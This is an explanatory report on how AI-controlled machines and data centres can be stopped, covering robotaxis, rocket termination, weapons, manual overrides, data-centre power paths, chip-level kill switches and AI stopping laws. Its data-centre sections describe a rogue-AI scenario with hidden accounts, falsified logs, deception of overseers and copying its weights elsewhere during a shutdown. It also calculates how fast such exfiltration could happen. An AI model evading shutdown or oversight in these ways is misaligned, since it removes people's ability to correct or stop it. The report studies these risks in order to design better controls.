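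Cruise chose to update the software on all 950 copies of its driving system, and reported that the update would have kept the car stationary. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles without the update. Cruise had driven little more than 5 million miles, so ordinary driving would probably not have revealed the fault. An interlock does not require engineers to foresee the particular collision, but a car would block the road after every scrape until someone responded, and remote staff can be overwhelmed.

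### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power failure put out the traffic lights across a third of San Francisco, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025). Waymo, the city's largest robotaxi operator, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis of a bill that followed. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. The mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company clear the streets.

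Waymo, quoted by Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, said its cars sometimes request a "confirmation check" from remote staff at a dark traffic signal. The blackout produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Fortune (2025) quotes Koopman calling this an "operational management failure", apparently not a software failure in the cars.

The committee reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, though not all the cars are on the road at once. That can be enough when cars get into difficulty independently, but a blackout causes the same difficulty for many cars at once. Suppose each assistant needs 30 seconds per request, so that 70 of them clear 140 a minute. If 200 requests arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes a car that stops in a junction and requests help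 will wait there for more than four minutes.

Stalled cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote system treats each car separately.

Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to its depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reported. It later gave the cars information about regional power failures so that they could act more "decisively" without swamping the remote staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo updates its fleet of driverless robotaxis to prevent future power outage* (2025). This addresses the cause Waymo identified, but by relying less on human confirmation. That is probably reasonable at an ordinary junction where the lights are out. But an earthquake may also damage the streets and knock out the mobile network, so the cars could need help when nobody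 can reach them. Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars would handle that case.

### What California gives its emergency crews

California Vehicle Code section 38751, as published by FindLaw and in force since July 1, 2026, requires driverless car companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. The person who answers must be able to immobilise the car, have it move as an official directs, or let the official move it. Each car must have a two-way voice link that reaches remote staff, also within 30 seconds. Officials can also declare an area off limits, which gives the company two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area, while the cars keep working elsewhere.

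The state's detailed rules, adopted in April, also require each company to update its instructions for emergency crews every year, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The instructions must explain how to remove a car from the road, according to Inside Global Tech. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies applying to deploy driverless cars to report any of their vehicles that were immobilised in the previous 12 months. The regulator can now limit a fleet's size, area, speed or hours. Under the 2018 rules, it could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, as it did with Cruise.

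Most of these powers depend on a telephone, a mobile network and the car's software. The exception is the override inside the car. The law entitles police and firefighters to use an override where a car is "equipped with" one, but this section does not itself require cars to have one. The law also exempts large goods vehicles from the voice-link and override provisions, leaving the regulator to write separate rules for them.

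Senate Bill 1246, which the committee considered in June 2026, would require a manual override in every commercial driverless vehicle, so that trained people could switch the vehicle off or put it in neutral and push it away. According to the committee, Waymo's cars already have such a system, while the purpose-built cars of its rival Zoox have no steering wheel to use as an override. The bill would also require one remote worker for every five passenger vehicles, or 600 people if all 3,000 of Waymo's were running. The committee cites research by Bogg and Birrell in which supervisors performed best when overseeing five to seven vehicles. But that research tested people who watched vehicles continuously, while Waymo's assistants mostly answer requests, so the ratio does not directly apply to them.

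The committee warned that federal law might prevent the state from imposing the bill's design rules for overrides, and called its fixed arrival times for technicians unrealistic in city traffic. The industry's association asked legislators to see how the new 30-second rule worked before acting. That rule should shorten telephone waits, but it does not ensure that the vehicle is moved. At a hearing on the blackout, Waymo and city officials agreed that the company relied too much on emergency crews to clear its vehicles, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA.

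Emergency crews sometimes need to hold a driverless car still rather than push it. After the Cruise accident, rescuers found the woman pinned beneath the car, and any movement could have injured her further. Blocks wedged against the wheels would hold the car in place without relying on its software or its maker.

### Ending a flight

A rocket can't pull over like a car, so if it leaves its planned path, its launch team may have to destroy it before it can reach a populated area. Traditionally, a safety officer watches the rocket's predicted impact point on a map. If that point crosses a line drawn before launch, the officer sends a coded radio command to the flight termination system.

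That system has its own antennas, receivers and batteries, usually in duplicate, so that it still works if the rocket's guidance computer or main power fails. On a solid-fuelled rocket, an explosive charge splits the casing, because burning solid fuel can't be switched off. The pressure then drops and the thrust ends. On a liquid-fuelled rocket, the system can close the fuel valves, or burst the tanks so that less fuel reaches the ground.

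Many newer rockets carry computers that compare the rocket's position with preset limits and end the flight without human action if it crosses them. SpaceX's Falcon 9 began using such a system operationally in 2017. These systems react faster than a person and do not need a radio link, but they run on software, so their safety depends on keeping that software simple, testing it thoroughly and separating it from the guidance system.

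An independent command is useless if the device it triggers is too weak. During the first full flight test of SpaceX's Starship in April 2023, the termination charges fired, but the tumbling rocket took about 40 seconds to break up. SpaceX strengthened the system before the next flight.

Operators have more options with a large drone, because it may be able to land. When drones lose their radio link, they commonly follow a programmed routine, such as circling or returning to base. This saves the aircraft if it works. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its link, failed to turn back because of a software fault, and strayed into restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control.

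Simply cutting a drone's engine can make its landing place less certain. A long-winged drone that glides 20 metres for every metre it descends could travel 60 kilometres from a height of 3 kilometres. Designers may add a parachute or a mechanism that forces the drone into a steep dive. A dive confines the crash to a small area but destroys the drone, while a drone under a parachute drifts with the wind. Destroying the drone is usually acceptable over open sea or an empty test range, but over a city a controlled descent to a chosen site is better if the controls still work.

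A termination receiver can also respond to the wrong signal. In March 1999, a Global Hawk prototype dived into the ground in California after receiving a termination signal from a test at another military range. Ten years later, the US Air Force had the opposite problem when operators lost control of an armed Reaper drone over Afghanistan. A fighter pilot shot out its engine before it could cross the border.

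### Weapons that lose contact

The Reaper's operators wanted to stop it but could not reach it. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets US policy on that problem. The January 2023 version requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. If a weapon cannot do this, it must end the engagement or get further human input before continuing. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off.

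The directive does not require a physical override. The weapon's program may have to determine that the weapon has exceeded its limits. If an enemy jams the radio link, the operator can neither give further input nor order a stop.

Jamming is easy because radio signals weaken with the square of distance. If an operator is 10 kilometres from a drone and a jammer with the same power and antenna is 1 kilometre from it, the jammer's signal reaches the drone 100 times as strong as the operator's. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to jamming with drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable as they fly, and with drones that can follow a target by themselves in the last part of an attack. A jammer cannot block commands sent through the cable, but the cable can snap, and the drone's software still has to carry out the commands.

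| When contact is lost, the weapon | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| holds fire and lands or returns | it attacks nothing without a person's approval | a jammer can disarm it, and the enemy may capture it |
| continues to a target a person has already chosen | late jamming does not protect the target | nobody can call it off if civilians arrive |
| selects new targets itself | it keeps fighting despite jamming | nobody can interrupt a repeated mistake |

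Under the original 2012 version of the directive, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle lost communications, it was not allowed to select and attack targets that an authorised person had not already chosen.

The case for stopping a weapon when it loses its link to the operator is that a person may learn something the weapon cannot detect, such as a surrender or an ambulance near the target. The lost link also suggests that conditions have changed. The military objection is that an enemy could then stop the weapon by jamming the link with a cheap transmitter. Armed forces that expect jamming therefore have a strong incentive to give weapons more autonomy. A missile in its last seconds also cannot simply stop, because it will come down somewhere, perhaps on a building the operator had meant to avoid.

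The idea of disarming a weapon nobody controls is older than computers. The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. A 1996 protocol on land mines requires anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves, normally within 30 days. As a backup, each mine must also stop working when a component such as its battery runs out, which neither jamming nor a programming error can reverse. No more than one in 1,000 may still function after 120 days.

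A similar limit could work for an attack drone, with a separate timer that disconnects the detonator after the drone loses contact. At 30 metres per second, a drone could travel 36 kilometres while still armed if the limit were 20 minutes, but only 3.6 kilometres if it were 2 minutes. A short limit would let the drone finish an attack that a person had approved, but not search for another target. The timer would not protect civilians who arrived during those 2 minutes.

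A remote operator may be too slow even when the link works. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) contrasts automated systems that act in milliseconds with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 had about 30 minutes to assess a warning of incoming nuclear missiles and judged it false. The essay argues that network delays and missing information make remote supervision riskier, and that people lose concentration when they watch machines that rarely need them. It presents no measurements, but the Cruise timeline is consistent with its arguments. Where sailors work beside an automatic gun, a switch wired into the firing circuit avoids the network delay and cannot be jammed, though someone still has to decide to use it.

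### A control that anyone present can use

Most people who will need to stop an AI-controlled machine are not operators, officers or firefighters. In Perez's kitchen-fire scenario, for example, a child is home alone when an AI agent lets the oven overheat. The child may see the smoke before anyone else, but lacks the permissions needed to stop the oven, which has no mechanical control.

An AI agent may not recognise the danger either. Perez cites tests published in 2025 by Zhou and colleagues, in which the best model, acting as a household assistant, identified fewer than one in seven unsafe situations. Newer models may do much better, but the child's safety should not depend on that.

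Perez proposes legally requiring suppliers of physical equipment that an AI agent controls to fit a clearly marked manual control that is non-digital and independent of the agent. Anyone present could use it to start a safe stop, without a password or technical knowledge. His precedents include the escalator stop button and the passenger alarm on trains.

On an electric oven, this could be a knob that disconnects the heating elements, and no program could reconnect them until someone turned it back. The light and cooling fan could stay on. If food were already burning, the knob would cut the heat but not put out the fire. Perez accepts that the duty helps only with hazards that someone present can interrupt. An automatic thermal cut-out, which many ovens already have, would also work when nobody is in the kitchen.

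The duty is harder to apply to machines that can hurt someone by stopping suddenly. A visitor who stopped a hospital patient's infusion pump could do serious harm, so the control might have to sound an alarm and switch the pump to a safe setting. A humanoid robot may fall when it loses power. In a driverless car, a passenger's control would have to start a safe stop, which again raises the question of whether to stop in the traffic lane or at the kerb.

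A control on the outside of the car could also let a robber trap a passenger. In 2023, activists in San Francisco found that they could immobilise robotaxis by placing a traffic cone on the bonnet. The cone worked through the car's sensors and software, much as a wire across railway tracks stops trains through the signalling system. Anyone could do this without permission, including a robber. For cars, it would make more sense to have a control that anyone inside can use, and another that emergency crews can operate with a key like those they already carry for lifts.

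Perez's wording allows for such differences because it requires a safe stop rather than a power cut. Regulators would still have to define that stop for each kind of machine. Ovens, heaters and power tools are the easiest place to start because a local switch is cheap and turning them off is usually safe.

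## Could an AI be stopped by cutting power to its data centre?

A knob can switch off an oven because a single cable supplies it. The AI agent that let the oven overheat probably runs in a data centre hundreds of miles away, which engineers have designed to keep running if it loses one cable or even its whole grid connection. People can still cut the power, but they generally have to do it inside the building, between the backup supply and the servers. This stops only what runs in that building.

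### From the grid to the rack

Electricity arrives from the utility's substation and passes through transformers that lower its voltage. It then reaches a transfer switch, which connects the building either to the grid or to the site's own generators, usually diesel. When the grid fails, the switch's controller starts the generators and switches the building to them. This takes at least several seconds, but a server can run for only a few hundredths of a second without power. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS), essentially a battery with fast electronics, keeps the servers running until the generators take over. Cables run from the UPS through distribution panels to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers.

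| Where someone opens the circuit | Who can usually do it | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Breaker at the substation | The utility | The whole data centre, on batteries and then generators |
| The site's main breaker | Data centre staff | The same |
| Breaker between the UPS and the servers | Data centre staff | Other halls, and any server with a second supply |
| Panel for one row of racks | Data centre staff | The other rows |
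| A rack's own breakers | Data centre staff, sometimes the customer | The other racks |

As with the water pump, it works best to cut the power close to the machine. But engineers commonly give each server two power supplies on separate paths, so that it keeps running if one electrical panel fails. Stopping the server requires cutting both paths.

The effect of cutting power also depends on where the batteries are. If they are in the racks, opening a row's panel leaves each rack running until its own battery is empty. According to the *Incident Review* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, some data centres use central UPS units of 2 to 5 megawatts each, while others put units of 3 to 4 kilowatts in the racks. A 50-megawatt data centre would need between 10 and 25 of the large units, or more than 12,000 of the small ones.

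Large breakers usually have a button or handle on the front that opens them mechanically, so they are physical overrides. Many also accept commands over the building's network. Those commands pass through software, and an AI that has broken into the network might block them or send its own.

### Data centres that left the grid and kept running

Data centres in northern Virginia, the world's largest cluster, have dropped off the grid without their servers stopping. On July 10, 2024, a high-voltage line there faulted six times in 82 seconds as automatic equipment tried to reconnect it. NERC found that each fault lasted less than a tenth of a second, but data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts switched to backup power.

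The data centres' own controls, not the utility, had disconnected them from the grid. Many of these controls count disturbances and, typically after three in a minute, switch the site to backup power until a person reconnects it. About 1,260 megawatts of demand stayed off the grid for hours.

A larger event followed on July 22, 2026, when a conductor pulled loose from a line at 7:56 a.m. Data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts switched to backup power, the largest such transfer that PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, had experienced. The first 2,970 megawatts to leave the grid raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect about a minute later. Preliminary findings from the utility Dominion, presented alongside Wharton (2026) in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, indicate that the data centres returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

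These events are good evidence that disconnecting a data centre from the grid would not stop its servers for some time. They do not show how long the servers could have kept running, because the grid remained available and the owners could reconnect whenever they chose. Dominion also found that one data centre had fed current back into the broken line three times. A crew that disconnects a site at the substation should therefore not assume the cable on the data centre's side is dead.

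The 2026 event also gives an idea of how a sudden shutdown would affect everyone else on the grid. PJM lost nearly 4% of its load in about a minute. The frequency rose from 60 to 60.092 hertz, and PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes. The grid could probably cope with losing any single data centre. Disconnecting many at once would be riskier, because the rise in voltage could cause other data centres to switch to their generators, as it did in the second wave.

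Officials already rely on data centres being able to run without grid power. In May 2026, the US energy secretary authorised the grid operator PJM to order data centres to run their backup generators as a last resort in a power shortage, according to Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power* (2026). During a heatwave that July, PJM warned large users in three areas that it might give this order, but it did not. Such an order would require them to be ready to switch to backup power within 15 minutes, according to ReliabilityFirst, a regional grid-reliability body.

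New rules will probably make data centres slower to disconnect from the grid. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, expects mandatory standards soon for staying connected through brief disturbances, and PJM expects them in 2027. These standards would protect the grid, but data centres would still have their batteries and generators.

### Twelve hours of diesel

A data centre can operate for hours after the utility disconnects it. Its batteries need to last only until the generators start, so operators commonly install enough for 5 to 15 minutes. The Uptime Institute, whose ratings the industry widely uses, requires enough generator fuel on site for 12 hours, and many sites store more.

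| Time after the utility disconnects the site | What powers the servers |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The batteries |
| 10 seconds to 1 minute | The generators, once they have started |
| 5 to 15 minutes | Nothing, if the generators failed to start |
| 12 hours | Nothing, if the site held only the minimum fuel and received no more |
| Days | The generators, if tankers keep arriving |

A diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 litres for each kilowatt-hour, so a 50-megawatt data centre would need about 13,500 litres an hour. A road tanker carrying 30,000 litres would keep it running for a little over two hours. If police stopped the tankers at the gate, disconnecting the site from the grid would shut it down slowly but fairly dependably. Some AI companies have built their own gas-fired power stations because the grid could not supply them quickly enough. This method would not work at those sites,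 where the equivalent of opening the substation breaker is closing a valve on the gas pipeline.

An AI could use the twelve hours of generator power to copy itself elsewhere. Suppose its weights, the numbers that training produces and that the model needs to run, fill one terabyte. Sending them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, so the AI could send 54 copies before the fuel ran out. The switch to generators might also alert it that someone was trying to stop it. It therefore makes sense to cut the network connections before the power.

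Opening breakers inside the building is much faster. If a hall has 25 large UPS units and an electrician takes 30 seconds to open each output breaker, the servers are off in about 13 minutes. Four electricians would need just over three minutes. But these figures assume that the staff are present, willing and sure which breakers to open. When OVHcloud's data centre in Strasbourg caught fire in March 2021, the firefighters found no master switch, and cutting the power took about three hours, according to the local fire service.

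### The emergency power-off button

Some data centres have a master switch, called an emergency power-off (EPO) button, that cuts the supply to all the servers in a room, including the supply from the batteries, and usually stops the cooling as well. It protects firefighters from live equipment and keeps fans from spreading smoke. It would also stop an AI running in that room.

The US National Electrical Code doesn't require every data centre to have an emergency power-off button. Its article on computer rooms lets builders follow more lenient wiring rules if they provide controls for disconnecting the servers and the cooling, within reach of staff and firefighters. A builder who follows the ordinary wiring rules can leave the button out. The article also exempts critical sites that have trained staff always available, an agreed procedure for cutting the power, and suitable fire protection.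 An AI company could reasonably argue that its data centre qualifies.

Operators have good reason to avoid the button, because a single press can stop thousands of servers. Programmers call the cover over such a switch a "molly-guard". According to the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, it is named after Molly, a programmer's young daughter, who pressed the power switch of an IBM mainframe twice in one day. People have also pressed the button deliberately. In April 2007, an aggrieved technician at the organisation that runs California's power grid broke the glass over the button and pressed it. This cut the organisation off from the electricity market, though nobody lost power.

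Fear of needless shutdowns also affects how the button is wired. In many installations, pressing it sends current to the breakers' shunt coils, the kind that worked at Salem. With this design, a loose wire cannot cut power to the room, but it can disable the button without anyone noticing. A full test would shut down the servers, so operators have a strong incentive to put it off.

The button may also depend on firmware, the software built into a device. Some UPS units have a terminal for the button's wire, but the unit's controller reads the signal and switches off the output. An engineer who wants to use the button to stop an AI has to trace the signal's path from the button to whatever cuts the power, as with any other emergency stop button.

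### Six rungs on a ladder

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, considers who would carry out a shutdown in the United States. It lists the possible responses in order, ending with the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Response | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company running the AI detects the problem | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
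| 2 | The developer or cloud provider cuts its network access and passwords | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | The developer shuts down the model | Copies run on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | The data centre's operator shuts down the facility | The operator refuses, is out of reach or has lost control of its systems |
| 5 | Authorities make network companies disconnect the site | They miss a connection, or their legal powers prove inadequate |
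| 6 | The utility cuts the electricity | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Authorities need the last safeguard only if the others have failed. The paper gives four ways this could happen. The developer may be unwilling to act, the developer may be unable to act, the AI may have taken over the monitoring and passwords, or people may not agree in time that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI could bring about all four by deceiving or coercing people. The same AI would then cause failures in five safeguards that look separate.

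The paper's scenario is deliberately moderate, because officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a catastrophe. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading AI model, adapts it for commercial hacking work, and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The model's developer has no control over the adapted version. Over several weeks, the AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and creates new accounts for itself. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees, and the firm does not notice because the logs are falsified.

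The paper identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail. Among them, the AI may be hard to locate, backup power may keep it running, and it may be unclear which institutions have the authority to act. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so an AI could be operating at many sites that are smaller and less visible than the one where it was trained. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if companies won't act voluntarily, the realistic option is to go through the courts, and that cutting the grid supply is "at best a weak backstop". Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) adds that waiting for a court order could give the AI time to copy itself.

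The paper's diagnosis is convincing for the sixth rung, but it also makes the fourth rung look more valuable. In the scenario, the data centre's staff could walk to the firm's racks, disconnect the network cables and open the breakers within minutes. Backup power would make no difference, and other customers' servers would keep running. A court order addressed to whoever has the keys to the room would therefore achieve more than one addressed to the utility.

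That person may not want to act. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that cutting off an AI locally is technically trivial, since "you literally unplug a cable", but that companies have little incentive to do it. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also argues that revenue discourages companies from acting, and adds that they have found reasons to dismiss each warning sign so far. The risk of losing customers is easier to estimate than the risk from an AI, so a company will tend to wait for better evidence.

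### One dark building

In October 2022, batteries caught fire in a data centre in Pangyo, south of Seoul, that several internet companies used. About an hour and a half later, the operator cut power to the entire data centre so that firefighters could use water safely. Kakao, which runs South Korea's main messaging service, had about 32,000 servers there and needed more than five days to restore everything. Naver, the country's largest search company, also had servers there, but it kept copies of its services elsewhere, and most of the affected services were back within about 12 hours.

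Kakao's engineers had not prepared for the loss of the building, but Naver's had. A commercial AI model is more like Naver's services, because its developer runs it at several sites to serve more customers and to survive failures. This means there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* observes. If a model runs at ten sites and authorities have a 95% chance of stopping each one in time, they have about a 60% chance of stopping all ten. With thirty sites, the chance falls to about 21%. Any site that survives with its network connection intact can also send copies of the model to new sites.

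An AI agent consists of a model and a small program that carries out the model's instructions. Copies of the program can run on thousands of ordinary machines, but they do nothing useful without a model to call. If the model's weights exist only at the developer's sites, shutting off the model there stops every copy of the agent. If the agent has stolen the weights, or can switch to a model that anyone can download, it can keep running.

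Colgan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and exclude agents that can quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. They write that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if such an agent moves faster than people can find it and issue an order. Vermeer considers a worldwide shutdown almost impossible, but thinks local cut-offs could have been enough for the incidents seen so far.

A power cut should still work in several common cases:

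- A company is training a new model on thousands of connected chips at one site, and nobody has copied the weights elsewhere.
- A hospital, factory or army runs an AI on its own computers, without a connection to the internet.
- A firm has adapted a model and runs it only on rented racks, as in the Brown scenario, and the AI has not yet copied itself.
- The AI needs more memory and computing power than it could obtain unnoticed anywhere else.

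The last condition is weaker than it looks, because engineers keep finding ways to run capable models on less hardware. In all four cases, the weights remain on the storage drives after the power is cut, so someone could restart the AI. Whoever opens the breaker should therefore padlock it open, as electricians do when they work on a circuit.

### Hospitals in the same building

The harm to bystanders depends on how the data centre divides its equipment. In a colocation data centre, customers rent floor space and keep their own servers in locked cages, usually on their own circuits, so staff can cut power to one customer and leave the others running. In a cloud data centre, many customers' programs may share one server, so no breaker can cut off just one customer. The operator can either stop that customer's programs through software or cut power to the machines and stop every customer using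 them.

If a data centre loses power, a hospital that keeps its records there can lose access to test results, prescriptions and appointments. In July 2022, a heatwave disabled both data centres of Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust. Staff switched to paper records, postponed some treatment, and waited weeks for the last systems to return. The hospitals stayed open, but doctors had to treat patients without information they normally use. This is a reason to warn hospitals before a planned shutdown, if there is time and the warning would not also reach the AI.

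Restoring the power can do damage as well. In May 2017, British Airways cancelled flights for about 75,000 passengers after a contractor disconnected the supply to a data centre near Heathrow. The airline's parent company blamed most of the damage on the uncontrolled way the power came back. NERC also warns grid operators that large data centres can unbalance the supply if they reconnect all at once.

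In the Brown scenario, leaving the AI running also endangers hospitals, because it has already broken into some of them. Shutting down the whole building could be justified if the AI were about to disable hospital equipment and nobody could tell which racks it was using. If staff know which racks the firm rents, they can stop the AI without the harm of a full shutdown. An accurate map of customers, servers and breakers therefore protects the hospitals better than another master switch.

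### Power that needs someone's permission

Power to a data centre could be set to go off by default, so that nobody has to notice a danger first. A timer could open the switch that supplies the racks unless a person resets it at regular intervals. If the timer is mechanical, no program can extend it. Trains have long had a similar device, the dead man's handle, which applies the brakes if the driver lets go. The timer's switch has to sit between the batteries and the servers, because a cut anywhere earlier would only start the generators.

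The main choice is how often someone has to reset it. The table assumes that people forget one reset in every 1,000.

| Reset due every | Longest wait before the power goes off | Needless shutdowns a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | 1 hour | About 9 |
| Day | 24 hours | About 1 every 3 years |
| Week | 7 days | About 1 every 19 years |

An hourly timer would cause too many shutdowns, and a weekly one would give an AI plenty of time to escape. An alarm before the deadline would reduce forgotten resets, which might make a daily or even hourly timer practical. But the timer only helps if people stop resetting it when something is wrong. In the Brown scenario, the firm's falsified logs looked normal, so its staff would have kept resetting the timer every day. A company that did not want to lose revenue would also keep resetting it, unless someone outside the company held the key.

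OpenAI has adopted a comparable rule for its staff. Axios reports that when an automated monitor flags an agent as dangerous, staff must pause it unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule still depends on the monitor to detect the danger and on software to carry out the pause.

The same principle could apply inside the chips. Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could stop unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. Withholding the message would stop the chips at every site at once, including sites nobody had found, but every site would also depend on one sender. A network connection that works 99.99% of the time is still down for about 53 minutes a year, and the chips would stop during any interruption longer than a minute.

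*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes how to make such a control hard to defeat. Each AI chip would contain thousands of small "security blocks" and would need a valid licence to work. A block generates a random number, the licensing authority signs it with a secret key, and the block's circuits check the signature. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. An AI that controlled the server could keep a licence from arriving, but that would only stop the chip. It would need the secret key to forge a licence. Someone with physical access to the chip would have to disable thousands of blocks to bypass the check.

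The proposal is a design and would cover only future chips. An earlier proposal from the Center for a New American Security would also make chips depend on a licence. Axios reports that versions of this technology already exist but would need strengthening against sophisticated attacks.

In September 2025, Richard Ho, then OpenAI's head of hardware, urged the industry to build kill switches into its AI hardware. *OpenAI hardware chief calls for kill switches to counter devious AI models* (Gülen, 2025) reports his argument that today's safety software assumes people can always pull the plug. Ho did not say they couldn't, but he called the models "really devious" and wanted to make sure people could. He also asked for sensors that continuously monitor the hardware for abnormal behaviour, and for protected areas within chips. The article does not explain how the kill switch would work or who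 would operate it, so Ho's talk is better evidence of concern inside a leading AI company than of a workable design.

| Control | Does it depend on firmware or other software? |
|---|---|
| Breaker that staff open by hand | No |
| Emergency power-off button | Not if it trips the breakers directly, but yes if a UPS controller reads it |
| Mechanical timer on the racks' supply | No |
| Message to each chip every minute | Depends on whether circuits or firmware check the message |
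| Petrie's security blocks | Not for the check itself, though software delivers the licence |
| Ho's kill switches | Unspecified |
| Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch, which blocks an agent's passwords | Yes, entirely |

The last product is the least independent, but it can stop a single agent without interrupting anyone else's work. It suits a customer-service agent that has made a mistake, but a breaker is better for an AI that might have gained access to the software.

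Chip makers have objected to built-in switches. Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that a kill switch in every chip would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. The objection is serious because whoever stole or controlled the signing key could switch off hospitals and banks as well as AI models. Splitting the key among several organisations would make it harder to steal, but getting them all to agree would take longer.

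## What do laws and bills require?

No one can order a company to switch off its chips unless a law gives them that authority, and few laws do. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stopping requirements in only seven.

That proportion makes the gap look somewhat worse than it is. The forty include thirteen American statutes on companion chatbots and twelve treaties, international codes, technical standards and company policies. The seven are nearly half of the remaining fifteen. Perez also left out laws on activities that existed before AI, such as California's rules for driverless cars. But only three of the seven (the EU's, Vietnam's and the older of Korea's two) provide a way to stop a system while it is running. The others mostly provide for suspending a service or ending a customer's right to use it.

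| Law | What has to stop | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A high-risk system | The staff of the company using it |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | A system that threatens life or body | The head of any central government agency |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI | A breach of safety duties, which may mean the service | The science minister, after an investigation |
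| Vietnam's Law on AI | A system involved in a serious incident | The developer or provider, or a state agency |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | A service whose provider refuses to correct it, or in serious cases | Regulators |
| China's 2026 rules on human-like AI | A service facing a major security threat | The provider, or regulators if it refuses to make corrections |
| California's AI Transparency Act | A customer's use of a system it has altered so that it can't label its output as AI-made | The system's provider, within 96 hours |

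None of the seven requires a hardwired control.

### Europe's two stop buttons

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as AI safety components in water or electricity supply. The company that supplies the system must build it so that a person can bring it to a halt in a safe state "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The company that uses the system chooses that person and, under Article 26(5), must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system is dangerous.

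For a water company, this means the supplier has to provide a button and a trained employee may press it, but no regulator has power over the button. National authorities can order a system off the market. The European Commission can make a company withdraw a general-purpose model and, if the company refuses, fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The button can be an icon on a screen, and its command can pass through the same software as the AI's commands. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, calls for constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself", but recitals are not binding on their own. The Act does not define a safe state, so the supplier has to work out what one is for a chemical reactor or a pumping station.

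Article 14 was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to no later than December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on January 20, 2027, requires most new machines to have an emergency stop that people can recognise and reach quickly. The main exceptions include hand-held machines. The rules on when the stop must be available and how it is reset are much like those in ISO's emergency-stop standard.

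The regulation therefore requires a device that a person can operate, but it allows software to connect that device to the motor if the control system is reliable enough. It also requires that people always be able to correct machines that change their behaviour as they learn, to keep them safe. In Europe, a factory robot run by AI will generally need a physical emergency stop, while an AI system that manages a water network may have only a stop icon on a screen.

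### Korea's shutdown order

Korea's older act contains the broadest emergency power in the survey. The head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to.

However, the science minister can only recommend that companies build such a shutdown. A company could therefore be ordered to use a control it never installed, and would presumably have good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no body has been set up to exercise it. Korea's newer act, in force since January 2026, funds research into how to implement the shutdown.

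Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the most complete of the national laws. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies can also order a suspension when necessary, without first showing that the company failed to act.

### What American states have enacted

As introduced, Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return to human control. The enacted text requires only a reasonable risk management policy, written after the system is deployed, that considers a recognised framework such as the one from NIST, the US standards institute. NIST's framework calls for ways to deactivate AI systems, but a power company that considered the framework without following it closely might not have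 a way to shut its AI down.

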